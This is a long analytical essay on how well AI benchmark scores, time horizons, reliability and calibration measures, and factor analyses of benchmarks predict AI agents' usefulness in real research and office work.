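The results varied widely with the kind of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, which means watching a model's progress and noticing problems. Their success rate was only 35% for launching a run and 25% for writing the code that serves finished models to users. The Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports success rates of 72% for answering technical questions and 29% for building the environments in which OpenAI trains and tests models.

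Broader categories show a similar spread. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure between August and October. It also reports that seemingly finished work can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

In September, before these figures came out, OpenAI announced that it had met its goal of building an automated research intern. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) describes this as a system that could carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. In October, agents working alone still failed at about two thirds of tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

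The two claims are compatible because the goal allowed for human direction and didn't say how often the system had to succeed. A Ukrainian account of the September report, *OpenAI заявила, що її AI-агенти вже виконують у 3,1 раза більше роботи*, reports that over half of the agents' successes on four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. If so, counting only unaided successes would cut the success rate on those tasks by more than half. An employer might not mind answering one question from an intern during a day's work, but someone who wants to run a hundred agents overnight needs to know how many will finish without help.

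### Naam's comparison

METR's tests suggest that the best models can do tasks that take people many hours, but the companies' own records show frequent failures on much shorter ones. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Ramez Naam tried to measure this gap using OpenAI's chart and a similar one that Google published when it released Gemini 4 Argon. He estimated from these charts the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time, and compared it with the length that benchmark scores would suggest.

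| | 80% horizon in the company's own work | How many times longer the benchmark estimate is |
|---|---|---|
| Google | about 9 minutes | 41 |
| OpenAI | about 16 minutes | 33 |

Naam concludes that charts like METR's badly mislead people about what AI can do and how quickly it is improving. OpenAI also reported in November that its models did worse on tasks from its employees than on METR's original tasks. The gap in performance is therefore real, but its size depends on several choices that have little to do with how good the models are.

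Naam's point that the gap is more than tenfold holds, but most of it could come from whose working time is counted. METR's times are for people who are generally skilled but new to the particular task. Someone who works on the same code every day and knows it well may be much faster, by up to ten times according to an estimate Naam mentions. If the companies' figures reflect the time of such an insider, as Naam assumes, and the full factor of ten applies, the gap shrinks to about three times at OpenAI and four times at Google.

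The benchmark horizons in this comparison are Naam's estimates, not METR's measurements. Naam derived them from Epoch AI's index of general capability, using a rule of thumb that the horizon doubles with every five points on the index. Multiplying Naam's figures gives about 8.8 hours for OpenAI and 6.2 hours for Google, but the longest 80% horizon on the METR chart that Naam reproduces is four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview. The rule comes from models that METR had tested, and it may not hold for stronger ones. An error of five points on the index would halve or double the gap.

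Ambiguous assignments make the companies' figures harder to interpret. METR tries to include everything a model needs in its instructions, whereas a researcher may type one line that doesn't say which file matters. Some requests may also be impossible, and tools may break. Naam raised OpenAI's success rates to allow for these problems, so the unadjusted horizon would be shorter than 16 minutes.

That adjustment is fair when comparing the model with its benchmark score, because nobody could have done the removed tasks. An evaluation of the model as an employee should keep most unclear requests, since dealing with them is part of the job. Hawkins's simulated office includes conflicting rules for the same reason.

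### Why the 80% horizon is so short

Using 80% rather than 50% also makes the gap look larger. OpenAI's two October success rates, 46% and 35%, are enough to draw a rough curve with the formula above. If the task length for each group is the geometric mean of its range's endpoints, about 2.8 and 5.7 hours, then k is 0.66, the 50% horizon is about 2.2 hours and the 80% horizon is about 16 minutes. The 80% horizon happens to match Naam's figure, though Naam adjusted the success rates and this calculation doesn't.

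On this curve, the 80% horizon is one-eighth of the 50% horizon, compared with about one-fifth in METR's original results. If METR's ratio still held, a benchmark horizon of 8.8 hours at 80% would be about 44 hours at 50%. The benchmark horizon would then be 20 times OpenAI's 2.2 hours at 50%, compared with 33 times Naam's 16 minutes at 80%.

The curve is probably flatter at OpenAI because its researchers give agents such different kinds of work. Suppose agents always succeeded at four fifths of their assignments and always failed at the rest, regardless of length. Their overall success rate would be 80% for tasks of a minute and for tasks of a week, so no single length would be the 80% horizon. Real agents aren't like that, but they did succeed three times as often at monitoring training runs as at writing code for serving models. So even with a 16-minute horizon, researchers can rely on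 agents for longer tasks of some kinds, but should be careful with even very short tasks of others.

The same calculation affects how fast progress appears to be. With OpenAI's March figures, it gives a 50% horizon of about 51 minutes, which grew by a factor of 2.6 by October, doubling about every five months. The 80% horizon rose only from about 13 minutes to 16. Naam found that 80% horizons grew much more slowly from June to October than forecasters had expected. The 50% horizons would have shown growth a little slower than in METR's tests.

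The curve is based on only two points, and most of these horizons lie outside the two-to-eight-hour range those points cover. OpenAI also warned that its researchers may have given agents different tasks as the models improved. If they gave agents harder work in October than in March, the models improved by more than the figures show.

Even taken at face value, the 33-fold gap may not last long. Closing it would take about five doublings, or a year and a half at METR's latest rate. Naam would reply that work inside companies is not improving that fast, and the 80% figures support this.

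### From activity to finished products

A completion rate covers only the tasks people give to AI, and it doesn't measure whether completing them led to anything useful. According to OpenAI, its median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October at list prices, and the most active tenth used at least $23,000 worth. But a company can spend heavily on agents and get little from them, and TechRadar notes that increased activity doesn't establish that research is going faster.

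OpenAI asked its staff what they would give up to keep the best agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. These are large sacrifices for tools that fail at more than half of two-to-four-hour tasks when left alone. They suggest that agents are useful well before they can work unaided, although the choices were hypothetical.

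METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot study that measured this help more directly. METR asked all the participants to make the same program for fine-tuning a model run faster, and randomly gave them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Each participant had eight hours of active working time. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others did in eight, which makes them 1.8 times as fast. Because the study measured what a person and a model produce together, it did not need to settle whether an agent can finish alone. But it covers only one task, and a program's running time is one of the easiest things to measure.

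METR also concluded that in October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the acceleration probably came from using AI in research. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes METR's range of uncertainty, about 1.3 to 3 times, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic told METR that the gain came mainly from AI assisting people rather than working alone, so measuring how often AI completes tasks alone may miss most of the benefit.

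METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) has limits as a check on benchmarks, because its main public evidence is that Anthropic's models were improving faster on benchmarks. METR also saw internal data and interviewed staff, but it discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, explaining that the details could help competitors. Outsiders therefore have to take much of the conclusion on trust.

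Outside the AI companies, researchers can track software until it reaches users. The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, as MIT Sloan reported in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026). If both figures applied to the same programmers, each release would involve more than twice as much coding activity as before.

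One explanation is that writing code is only part of producing software. Someone also has to decide what to build, review the changes and test the result. If coding takes up a share s of the work, and AI makes it 2.8 times as fast without changing anything else, output rises by a factor of

1 / (1 − s + s / 2.8)

With s at 0.36 this comes to 1.3, the increase in releases that Demirer and colleagues found. So their results are what one would expect if coding were a little over a third of the work and AI had sped up nothing else. Programmers may also have used AI for small improvements that they wouldn't otherwise have bothered with, or AI-written code may have needed more corrections before release.

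Downloads did not rise to match the increase in software. The new programs may have been less useful, or people may have been content with the ones they had. Either would limit how much a software company gains from faster coding, even if every release worked perfectly.

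## Testing for reliability with the methods of data science

Before a bank uses a statistical model to decide who gets a loan, its data scientists test the model on customers whose records were not used to train it. Hawkins wants people who evaluate AI to keep training and test data just as strictly apart, and complains that researchers often get round the separation, for instance by building training data around a particular benchmark. Hawkins proposes three tests, each adapting a routine check from data science to work that an AI employee might do, but reports no results for them.

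### The three proposals

The first method is out-of-time testing, in which forecasters fit a model to data from before a chosen date and check it against what happened afterwards. Hawkins's example is the 2008 Bitcoin white paper, which combined the work of many earlier researchers to solve an open problem and required no laboratory. An evaluator would train a system only on text that predates the paper, give it the research the paper drew on, and see whether it could produce something equivalent.

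In group testing, data scientists hold back a whole category of data from training, such as every house in one city, and check whether the model still works on that category. Hawkins would remove one subject from all the training text in one language, then ask the system to write a textbook on it in that language. For example, a system might have learned chemistry from English books and Finnish from novels and newspapers, without ever having seen chemistry explained in Finnish.

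The third test is the simulated office job with the conflicting rules, which measures how the system handles uncertainty.

Hawkins also grades each task by agency, meaning how much the system has to work out for itself. The difference between the three levels is clearest in the office job.

| Agency | What the evaluator specifies | Instructions in the office job |
|---|---|---|
| Low | The exact problem and what a solution should include | Follow the manual, watch for conflicts between rules 7 and 42, and either ask for information or refer the case |
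| Medium | The type of problem | Follow the manual and watch for conflicts between rules 7 and 42 |
| High | Only the general area | Follow the manual |

In the textbook example, a low-agency system is told which subject to write about, while a high-agency system has to notice which subjects have no textbook in a given language. A system that passes only at the low level could still be useful, but someone else has to find the problems first, which is a large part of the work in many jobs.

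### Training a model on old text

Nobody can remove all post-2008 knowledge from a finished model. Telling the model to ignore later events doesn't reliably work either, according to *Time Machine Experiments* (2026), especially when the later knowledge is only indirectly related to the question. The evaluator therefore has to train a new model from scratch for each cut-off date. This is expensive, and the result is a different model trained on less data. Out-of-time testing of this kind can show what a method of building models is capable of, but not whether the model an employer wants to use is any good.

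A few groups have trained such models anyway. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, describe one with 13 billion parameters, trained on English text from before 1931. They tested whether such models could write programs in Python, a language that dates from 1991, after seeing some examples. With 100 attempts at each problem, the models managed only one-line programs and small changes to the examples. One model was given a function that shifts every letter five places along the alphabet, and it changed a plus sign to a minus to produce the function that reverses the shift. This is a small success, but the model can't have remembered the answer from a programming textbook.

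Later text can get into even these models' training data, because some documents carry the wrong date and some old books have modern introductions. An earlier version of talkie had information about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, and the larger one has information about the United Nations and the division of Germany. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes a check for such leakage that uses questions about 2,344 dated events between 1700 and 2025. If a model correctly answers a question about an event after its cut-off, its training data probably includes later text. But later text can also help a model answer questions about earlier events, and a correct answer to one of those doesn't reveal the leak.

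Cleaning the text is difficult too. Older scanning software made so many mistakes that models learned only 30% as efficiently from its output as from human transcriptions. Simple corrections raised this to 70%. Levine and colleagues found that newer AI transcription was more accurate but sometimes inserted modern facts.

In February 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind suggested a harder version of the test: training a model on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it discovers general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. A Chinese newspaper report by 张 (2026), *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, describes an attempt by the independent researcher Michael Hla, who used only text from before 1900. Hla gave the model observations that had puzzled physicists, such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. One output described light as breaking up into many independent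 pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta. But the model mostly failed, producing plausible phrases from old physics without connecting them.

### Deciding what counts as equivalent

Hla's model gets some credit for its remark about pulses because we know what came later. A physicist in 1900 might have read the same sentence and thought it unimportant. With Bitcoin, a system might instead get too little credit. It might design a digital currency that works just as well but looks quite different, and a grader who compared it with the white paper would mark it wrong. Experts could judge the design on its merits, but they would have no evidence from actual use.

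The choice of inputs is also a problem. An evaluator who gives the AI exactly the papers that Bitcoin's inventor relied on has already done part of the research, because much of the achievement was finding out which old ideas belong together. Supplying a larger library would make the test fairer and harder.

The textbook test has the same problems with leakage and retraining, since traces of chemistry turn up in recipes, news stories and patents. But a Finnish chemistry teacher could judge the result fairly easily. An evaluator might avoid retraining by choosing a language in which nobody has published a textbook on the subject, though it would be hard to prove that the language had no other texts about it.

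A smaller experiment shows the value of testing across groups. 张 reports that Sendhil Mullainathan of MIT and colleagues gave a model several simulated planetary systems, all of which obeyed Newton's law of gravity. The model produced a different law for each system, and all of them were wrong. Comparing the systems showed that the model hadn't found a general law, whereas someone who looked at only one system might have seen a small error in an otherwise sound law.

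The office job is much easier to set up, because it needs no retraining and a computer can generate new documents for every test. Scoring it is harder. A system can avoid all wrong decisions by referring every case to the manager, but then it does no useful work, so the evaluator has to decide how many unnecessary referrals are as bad as one mistake. The evaluator also has to identify correctly which cases the rules leave open.

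### Questions that nobody can answer yet

Forecasting contests serve the same purpose as out-of-time testing without retraining anything. The organisers ask models about events that haven't happened yet, so the answers can't be in the training data, and then wait for the outcomes. In February, the forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) launched a continuing test of this kind called FutureEval. Its questions are about real events, such as whether an American state or an EU country would restrict the building of data centres.

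On September 5, 2026, an AI system won the Metaculus Cup for the first time. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that other AI systems came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), written by a forecaster who works with one of the AI forecasting companies, had warned in August that such tournaments are more like exhibition matches than strict comparisons.

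Metaculus also runs a stricter comparison between a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bots' average score per question against the professionals, where zero would be a tie:

| Season | Bots' score against professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
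| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer gap had a p-value of 0.935, which means two equally good teams would show a gap at least that large about 94% of the time. This doesn't prove the teams were equal, and four of the ten professionals individually finished above every bot. But in February Metaculus had projected that AI wouldn't overtake its professionals until mid-2027, and by the summer the gap had almost closed.

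Another test, ForecastBench, has produced similar results. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the best systems had probably caught up with people who have exceptional forecasting records. *Not So Fast*, by Good Judgment, a company that sells human forecasts, objects that systems which follow market prices will move whenever the market overreacts. It also points out that Metaculus's questions are all short-term. That limit is hard to avoid, because nobody can score a forecast about 2036 until then, when the model that made it will be long obsolete.

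Employers also tend to want conditional forecasts, such as what will happen if they raise a price or close an office. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier, and newer results weren't yet available in November 2026. A contest can't easily score such questions, because the office either closes or stays open and nobody sees what would have happened otherwise.

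### Unpublished physics

Evaluators don't have to wait for future events if they can find questions whose answers exist but have never been published. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan et al., 2026) contains 50 such problems from specialists in theoretical physics. Some came from the specialists' unpublished research notes. More often, the specialists changed the conditions of a calculation in one of their recent papers so that it had a new answer.

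One problem concerns a type of black hole in four-dimensional spacetime. A published paper solves a similar problem in five dimensions. To get the answer, a physicist has to find the paper, adapt its equations, and write a program that solves them without breaking down at the endpoints. One of the original authors needed about a day. The answers to all the problems are numbers that can't easily be guessed, so a computer can mark them.

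| Agent's model | Solved with web search | Solved without web search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 of 50 | 46 of 50 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

Astra missed one problem, which every other model also got wrong. At first it seemed to have missed several others, but the specialists found subtle errors in their own solutions, and Astra's answers turned out to be correct. Its answers cost less than $3 each on average.

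The models did almost as well without web access, even on problems that depend on formulas from specialised papers. Chandra and colleagues conclude that the models have memorised much of the physics literature. The answers weren't in that literature, so this isn't contamination in the usual sense, and a good physicist also remembers formulas. The greater risk is that some specialists had used AI to help solve their problems, so the answers may have leaked to the companies that run the models.

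In Hawkins's terms, these are low-agency tasks, or close to it, because somebody else has chosen the problem, made it precise and established that it has an answer. Chandra and colleagues say that in their experience, current agents are poor at switching from a problem that proves too hard to a simpler one that is equally interesting, and that the new problems they suggest tend to dwell on dull details. These are impressions, not measurements, but they suggest that an agent could score 98% on this test and much lower at the level of agency that a physicist running a research group needs.

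Each agent also tried every problem only once under each condition. Opus 5.5 solved 46 problems with web search and 46 without it, but they weren't the same 46. The model ran out of space on one problem when it had web search and made a small error on another when it didn't, and it solved each of them under the other condition. A single attempt per condition can't show whether web search caused these differences or the results would have varied anyway.

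### Five attempts at the same task

An 80% success rate, the standard in METR's stricter time horizons, sounds dependable. But if a system has an 80% chance of balancing the books each month, and the months are independent, the chance that it gets five months in a row right is

0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33

or one in three. At 90% per month the chance is 59%, and at 95% it is 77%. To have an 80% chance of five good months, the system would need to succeed about 95.6% of the time.

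AA-AnalystAgent measures this kind of repeated success. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AA-AnalystAgent* (2026) describes 80 private questions that an analyst might have to answer from real spreadsheets and reports, such as how much California's Medicaid programme spent on a particular service. Each model tries every question five times, starting afresh each time, and the main score counts only the questions the model answers correctly all five times.

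Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was right on 64% of its attempts, but nobody can calculate this score from that average alone.

| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | If it had a 64% chance on every question | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Right at least once in five attempts | 99% | 81% |
| Right on all five attempts | 11% | 41% |

The questions clearly weren't equally hard for it. It reliably got some right and never got others right, so its results were more repeatable than the simple calculation suggests. It still got 40% of the questions right on some attempts and wrong on others. Claude Opus 5 was also right on 64% of attempts, but it was considerably more consistent, getting 54% of the questions right all five times.

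OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has since reached 62.5%, as IBTimes UK reported in November. That is 50 of the 80 questions. Its average accuracy could lie anywhere in a wide range:

1. Five attempts at 80 questions make 400 attempts.
2. The 50 questions that Astra always got right account for 250 correct answers.
3. It got each of the other 30 questions wrong at least once, so it may have been right on each of them between zero and four times. That adds between 0 and 120 correct answers.
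4. The total is therefore between 250 and 370 out of 400, or between 62.5% and 92.5%.

If every question had been equally hard, the average would have been about 91%, near the top of the range. It appears to have been much lower, since the highest single-attempt accuracy on the leaderboard of Artificial Analysis' *AA-AnalystAgent Benchmark* is 71.3%, by a model called Inkling 2 Small. If Astra's average was no higher than that, it had at most 285 correct answers, and at most 35 of its 150 attempts at the other 30 questions succeeded. Astra was therefore fairly predictable, in that if it got a question wrong once, it usually got it wrong again.

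Repeatability matters more to an employer when the same kind of job comes back every month, because someone can then learn which jobs to hand over. If every job is different and the system does each one once, the number of mistakes depends only on average accuracy, and Inkling 2 Small would be at least as good. Artificial Analysis argues that an answer that is only sometimes right still needs checking, which is the work the agent was supposed to remove. That is true, but an agent that is always wrong about something also needs checking. Running it five times and comparing the answers won't necessarily expose the mistake, because the model may misread the task the same way each time. In 57% of the failures that Artificial Analysis classified, the model had settled early on a wrong interpretation.

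### Calibration

An employer with an imperfect system needs to know which work to check. Suppose two bookkeeping systems each process 100 accounts and get 70 right. The first gives every result a 70% chance of being right. The second gives 60 of its results a 90% chance, and 54 of those are right. It gives the other 40 a 40% chance, and 16 of those are right.

Both systems are perfectly calibrated: their stated confidence matches how often they are right. But only the second system's confidence separates its good work from its bad work, which researchers call discrimination. If the employer has time to check 40 accounts, checking the ones where the second system is least confident will catch 24 of the 30 errors. With the first system, the employer has to choose accounts at random and will catch about 12.

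The Brier score, which forecasters also use, takes account of both. It is the average of

(c − y)²

where c is the stated confidence and y is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. A lower score is better. The first system scores 0.21 and the second 0.15.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measured both qualities in 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The agents did 165 research tasks from the GAIA test and 26 customer service tasks from τ-bench. The researchers ran each task five times, reworded the instructions, made some tools fail, and asked the agents afterwards how confident they were.

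Calibration, or how closely a model's confidence matches its success rate, had improved noticeably in recent models, especially Anthropic's. Discrimination, or how well that confidence separates the model's successes from its failures, had improved on the customer service tasks but not on the research tasks, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones.

Consistency was low in all the models. Rabanser and colleagues measured it for each task as

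(2p − 1)²

where p is the share of attempts that succeed. A task that the agent always completes, or never completes, scores 1. Four successes out of five score only 0.36, and three score 0.04. Because steady failure counts as perfect consistency, this number means little unless one also knows the success rate. Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so, perhaps because larger models know more ways to approach a task and don't always choose the same one.

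The agents mostly coped well when a tool failed, but many did worse when someone phrased the same request differently. A human employee might well be stuck if the accounting software crashed, but would hardly be confused by "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription".

These results come from two tests, each run with one harness, and stronger models have come out since. Wrong answer keys can also distort results like these. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. On the full set, the agents looked more overconfident than they were because some of their confident, correct answers were marked wrong.

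The customer service tasks already resemble Hawkins's office job. An agent has to check who the customer is before it acts, and follow the company's rules when it changes bookings and issues refunds. The newest models broke the rules much less often than older ones, and the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount. But asking an agent after a task how confident it is doesn't show whether it would have stopped to ask before acting. Hawkins's version would test that, because the agent has to refer the case before anyone pays the refund.

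## How well benchmark scores predict other performance

An employer choosing a model for a particular job will rarely find a published test of exactly that job. Scores on other tests help only if models that do well on one kind of test also tend to do well on other tasks. Researchers can check this by comparing many models' results on many tests.

### ARC-AGI and everyday tasks

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, argue that tests of intelligence don't predict what users care about. They charted models' scores on the first two versions of ARC-AGI beside their ratings on LMArena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers to the same request. The models with higher ARC-AGI scores weren't always the ones people preferred. The scores also didn't match results on three other benchmarks: OpenBookQA (elementary science questions), a test of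 picking out names and similar details from text, and StackUnseen (programming questions). Dhar and colleagues conclude that evaluators should measure generality, meaning how broadly a model performs, instead of intelligence.

The conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports. The charts cover only a few models, and Dhar and colleagues report no correlation coefficients, so readers can't tell whether the tests are unrelated or just agree imperfectly.

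None of the comparison measures directly tests real work, either. LMArena records which answers people prefer, so a model that does the accounting correctly might lose votes because it writes curtly. The other three are benchmarks with set questions. If ARC-AGI disagrees with these measures, either ARC-AGI or the other measures could be poor guides to useful work.

### One factor behind many scores

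Larger comparisons find much more agreement. Epoch AI compared 15 benchmarks using rank correlation, which is 1 if two tests put the models in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. The median correlation was 0.79 for two benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for two in different categories. Scores in one category, such as mathematics, therefore predicted scores in another, such as programming, almost as well as they predicted other scores in the same category.

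Psychologists noticed the same pattern in people's test scores more than a century ago and developed factor analysis to study it. The method looks for a few hidden quantities, called factors, that could explain the correlations among many tests. A test's loading on a factor shows how closely its scores follow that factor. With only one factor, the squared loading is the share of the test's variation that the factor explains.

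In an early study of language models, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell and colleagues (2023) identified three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting text). The factors were correlated, but training models to follow instructions was associated with better reasoning and worse language modelling. The study covered only 29 models, and Burnell and colleagues warned that different tasks might have produced different factors.

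Ilić and Gignac later tried to model the tests on a public leaderboard by grouping them according to the ability each was supposed to measure, but *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* reports that they couldn't get such a model to fit the data. The model that did fit had a general factor behind every test and a narrower one for reading, writing and specialist knowledge. The general factor explained 65.6% of the variation in scores, and the tests' average loading on it was 0.81. Two tests that each had this loading and shared nothing else would correlate at about 0.66, which is 0.81 squared.

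In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) found that a few components could summarise the benchmark scores of many models not yet trained to follow instructions. The first component was a weighted average of scores on all the tests, while the next two mostly reflected reasoning and programming. Within each model family, the components rose steadily with the logarithm of the computing power used for training. This suggests that scale is one source of the common factor, since training a larger model on more text improves many abilities at once.

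*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) still finds a single factor, which accounts for 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks, with every loading above 0.76. The paper treats this partly as a fault in the benchmarks, because ten tests that measure much the same thing reveal little more than one. The objection is sound, although it also helps justify the new test that the paper introduces, which is meant to measure something different.

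### The Epoch Capabilities Index

If one factor explains most of the variation, a single number can summarise a model's performance fairly well. Epoch AI calculates such a number, the Epoch Capabilities Index, now from 41 benchmarks. Models from different years are hard to compare because they have seldom been tested on the same useful benchmarks. GPT-2 would score zero on a test of research mathematics, and a recent model would get nearly everything right on WinoGrande. But models released in between have been tested on both older and newer benchmarks, so their scores make it possible to place old and new models on the same scale.

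Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method. They assume that a model's score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply scores rise as capability increases. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. If α is 1, a model one unit above the difficulty scores 73%, and a model two units above scores 88%. A computer then finds the values of C, D and α that best fit the known scores. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks.

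The resulting units are arbitrary, so Epoch AI rescales them to put Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Only the differences between models' scores are meaningful, and the scale has no upper limit.

Ho and colleagues' capability estimates, which combine many benchmarks, predicted METR's time horizons better than most single benchmarks did. They fitted a line to about 60% of the models that had both measures and checked it on the rest. The estimates explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon, compared with 75% for GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and a median of 62% for the 18 benchmarks with enough data.

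In the same comparison, predictions based on SWE-bench Verified were less accurate than guessing the average horizon for every model. This is surprising, because SWE-bench Verified consists of real software repairs and METR's tasks are mostly software too. A test's resemblance to the work doesn't guarantee that it will predict well, although this result may also reflect a shortage of older models with SWE-bench scores.

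The rule of thumb that Naam used, in which five points on the index go with a doubling of the time horizon, follows from the fitted line:

horizon = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

The horizon doubles when C rises by ln 2 / 3.69, or about 0.19. GPT-5's C, at its high reasoning setting, is 0.84 higher than that of the first version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.68 higher than that of the second. If either gap is taken as 20 points on the published index, a doubling takes between 4.5 and 5.5 points.

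People apply the rule to both 50% and 80% horizons, which works as long as the 80% horizon remains a fixed fraction of the 50% one, such as the one-fifth in METR's original results. Epoch AI describes the rule as only a rough match at the time it launched the index. The rule also relates one set of benchmark results to another. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that extending it to work inside companies greatly overstates what agents can do there.

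*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) points out that combining so many benchmarks makes the index harder to interpret than a time horizon. A manager can picture a two-hour task but not the level of ability that an index score of 155 represents.

### Agreement across years and among current models

Correlations like these depend heavily on which models are compared. The table below gives invented scores for eight models on two invented tests.

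| Invented model | Release | Puzzle test | Office test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2022 | 10 | 12 |
| B | 2023 | 25 | 30 |
| C | 2024 | 45 | 40 |
| D | 2025 | 65 | 68 |
| E | 2026 | 81 | 85 |
| F | 2026 | 83 | 81 |
| G | 2026 | 85 | 87 |
| H | 2026 | 87 | 83 |

Across all eight models, the rank correlation between the tests is 0.88, which is higher than the medians Epoch AI found for real benchmarks. Among the four models from 2026, it is zero. In three of the six possible pairs of these models, the one that is better at the puzzles is also better at the office work. The puzzle test would therefore help a buyer choose a model from 2026 over one from 2023, but it would be no better than chance for choosing between the 2026 models.

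Epoch AI gives the same warning about its own correlations. The models with METR time horizons range from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and models that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test. This wide range probably explains much of the 85% figure for time horizons.

The lack of agreement among the four invented models from 2026 is an example of range restriction. Psychologists correct for this in hiring because the employer had to choose from all the applicants. A company buying a model today shouldn't make that correction, because it isn't considering the 2022 model. It needs to know how well the test separates the current models, which are often very close. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead on Epoch's index had changed 17 times since February 2024, and that a model typically held it for about seven weeks.

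This also helps reconcile the results of Dhar and colleagues with the factor analyses. When models are closely matched, small differences in training or chance can put them in a different order on each test, even if the tests' results agree well over several years. So ARC-AGI could be a reasonable guide to general progress but a poor way to choose between two models released around the same time.

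### Why the scores rise together

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* offers two explanations for the common factor in benchmark scores. In a "deep" world, a single ability determines how well models do at many tasks, so developers who improve it improve performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them and developers pay to improve each one. Benchmark scores would look much the same in either world.

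Which explanation is right matters to an employer with an unusual job. If there is one underlying ability, a model with high scores should also do well at work its developers never thought of. But if the developers trained each ability separately, the scores are of little use for predicting how well the model will do work they left out.

The essay finds some evidence for separate abilities. In its analysis of benchmarks created since 2023, the main component accounts for about half of the variation in scores. A second, much smaller component separates models that are good at acting as agents from those good at vision and advanced mathematics. The models that scored highest on this second component were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, hence the name "Claudiness". Anthropic had concentrated on programming agents, and its models had not become equally strong at everything else. The essay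 doesn't treat this as strong evidence, because the second component was only borderline statistically significant.

TheAgentCompany, the simulated software firm, has the most weight of any benchmark in this second component. Neither it nor the computer-use tests are among the dozen benchmarks that count most towards general capability in this analysis. Those dozen mainly test science, mathematics, programming and reasoning. "General capability" may therefore be a weaker guide to performance in office work than its name suggests.

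However, agent tests don't rank models completely differently. *Messier* (2026) describes a collection of agent benchmark results in which each model has a single ability score, fitted to its results with its most successful harness. These scores put 74 models in broadly the same order as Epoch's index, though the models' wide range of release dates would contribute to this agreement.

A common factor in benchmark scores can mislead because it depends on which models are compared. The small network that solved 76% of the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles would score zero on any test that required reading, and a comparison full of such networks would have no general factor. The published data have one because nearly all the models come from developers who were trying to make them good at most things.

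### What benchmark makers check

A statistical study can't show what a benchmark measures if the benchmark's makers never decided what it was for. Bean and colleagues examined how often benchmark makers decide this. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading machine learning and language processing conferences, narrowed them to 2,189 by keyword, and used GPT-4o mini and then human reviewers to select the final 445.

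| What the article did | Share of the 445 articles |
|---|---|
| Defined the quality its benchmark was meant to measure | 78.2% |
| Compared its results with similar benchmarks | 35.2% |
| Compared its results with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Compared its results with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty | 16.0% |

Nearly half of the definitions covered qualities whose meaning researchers dispute, such as harmlessness. Fewer than a third of the articles included a comparison with a more realistic setting, the closest thing in the table to a check on predictive validity. The lack of statistical tests matters most when models have similar scores, since a one-point lead may be chance.

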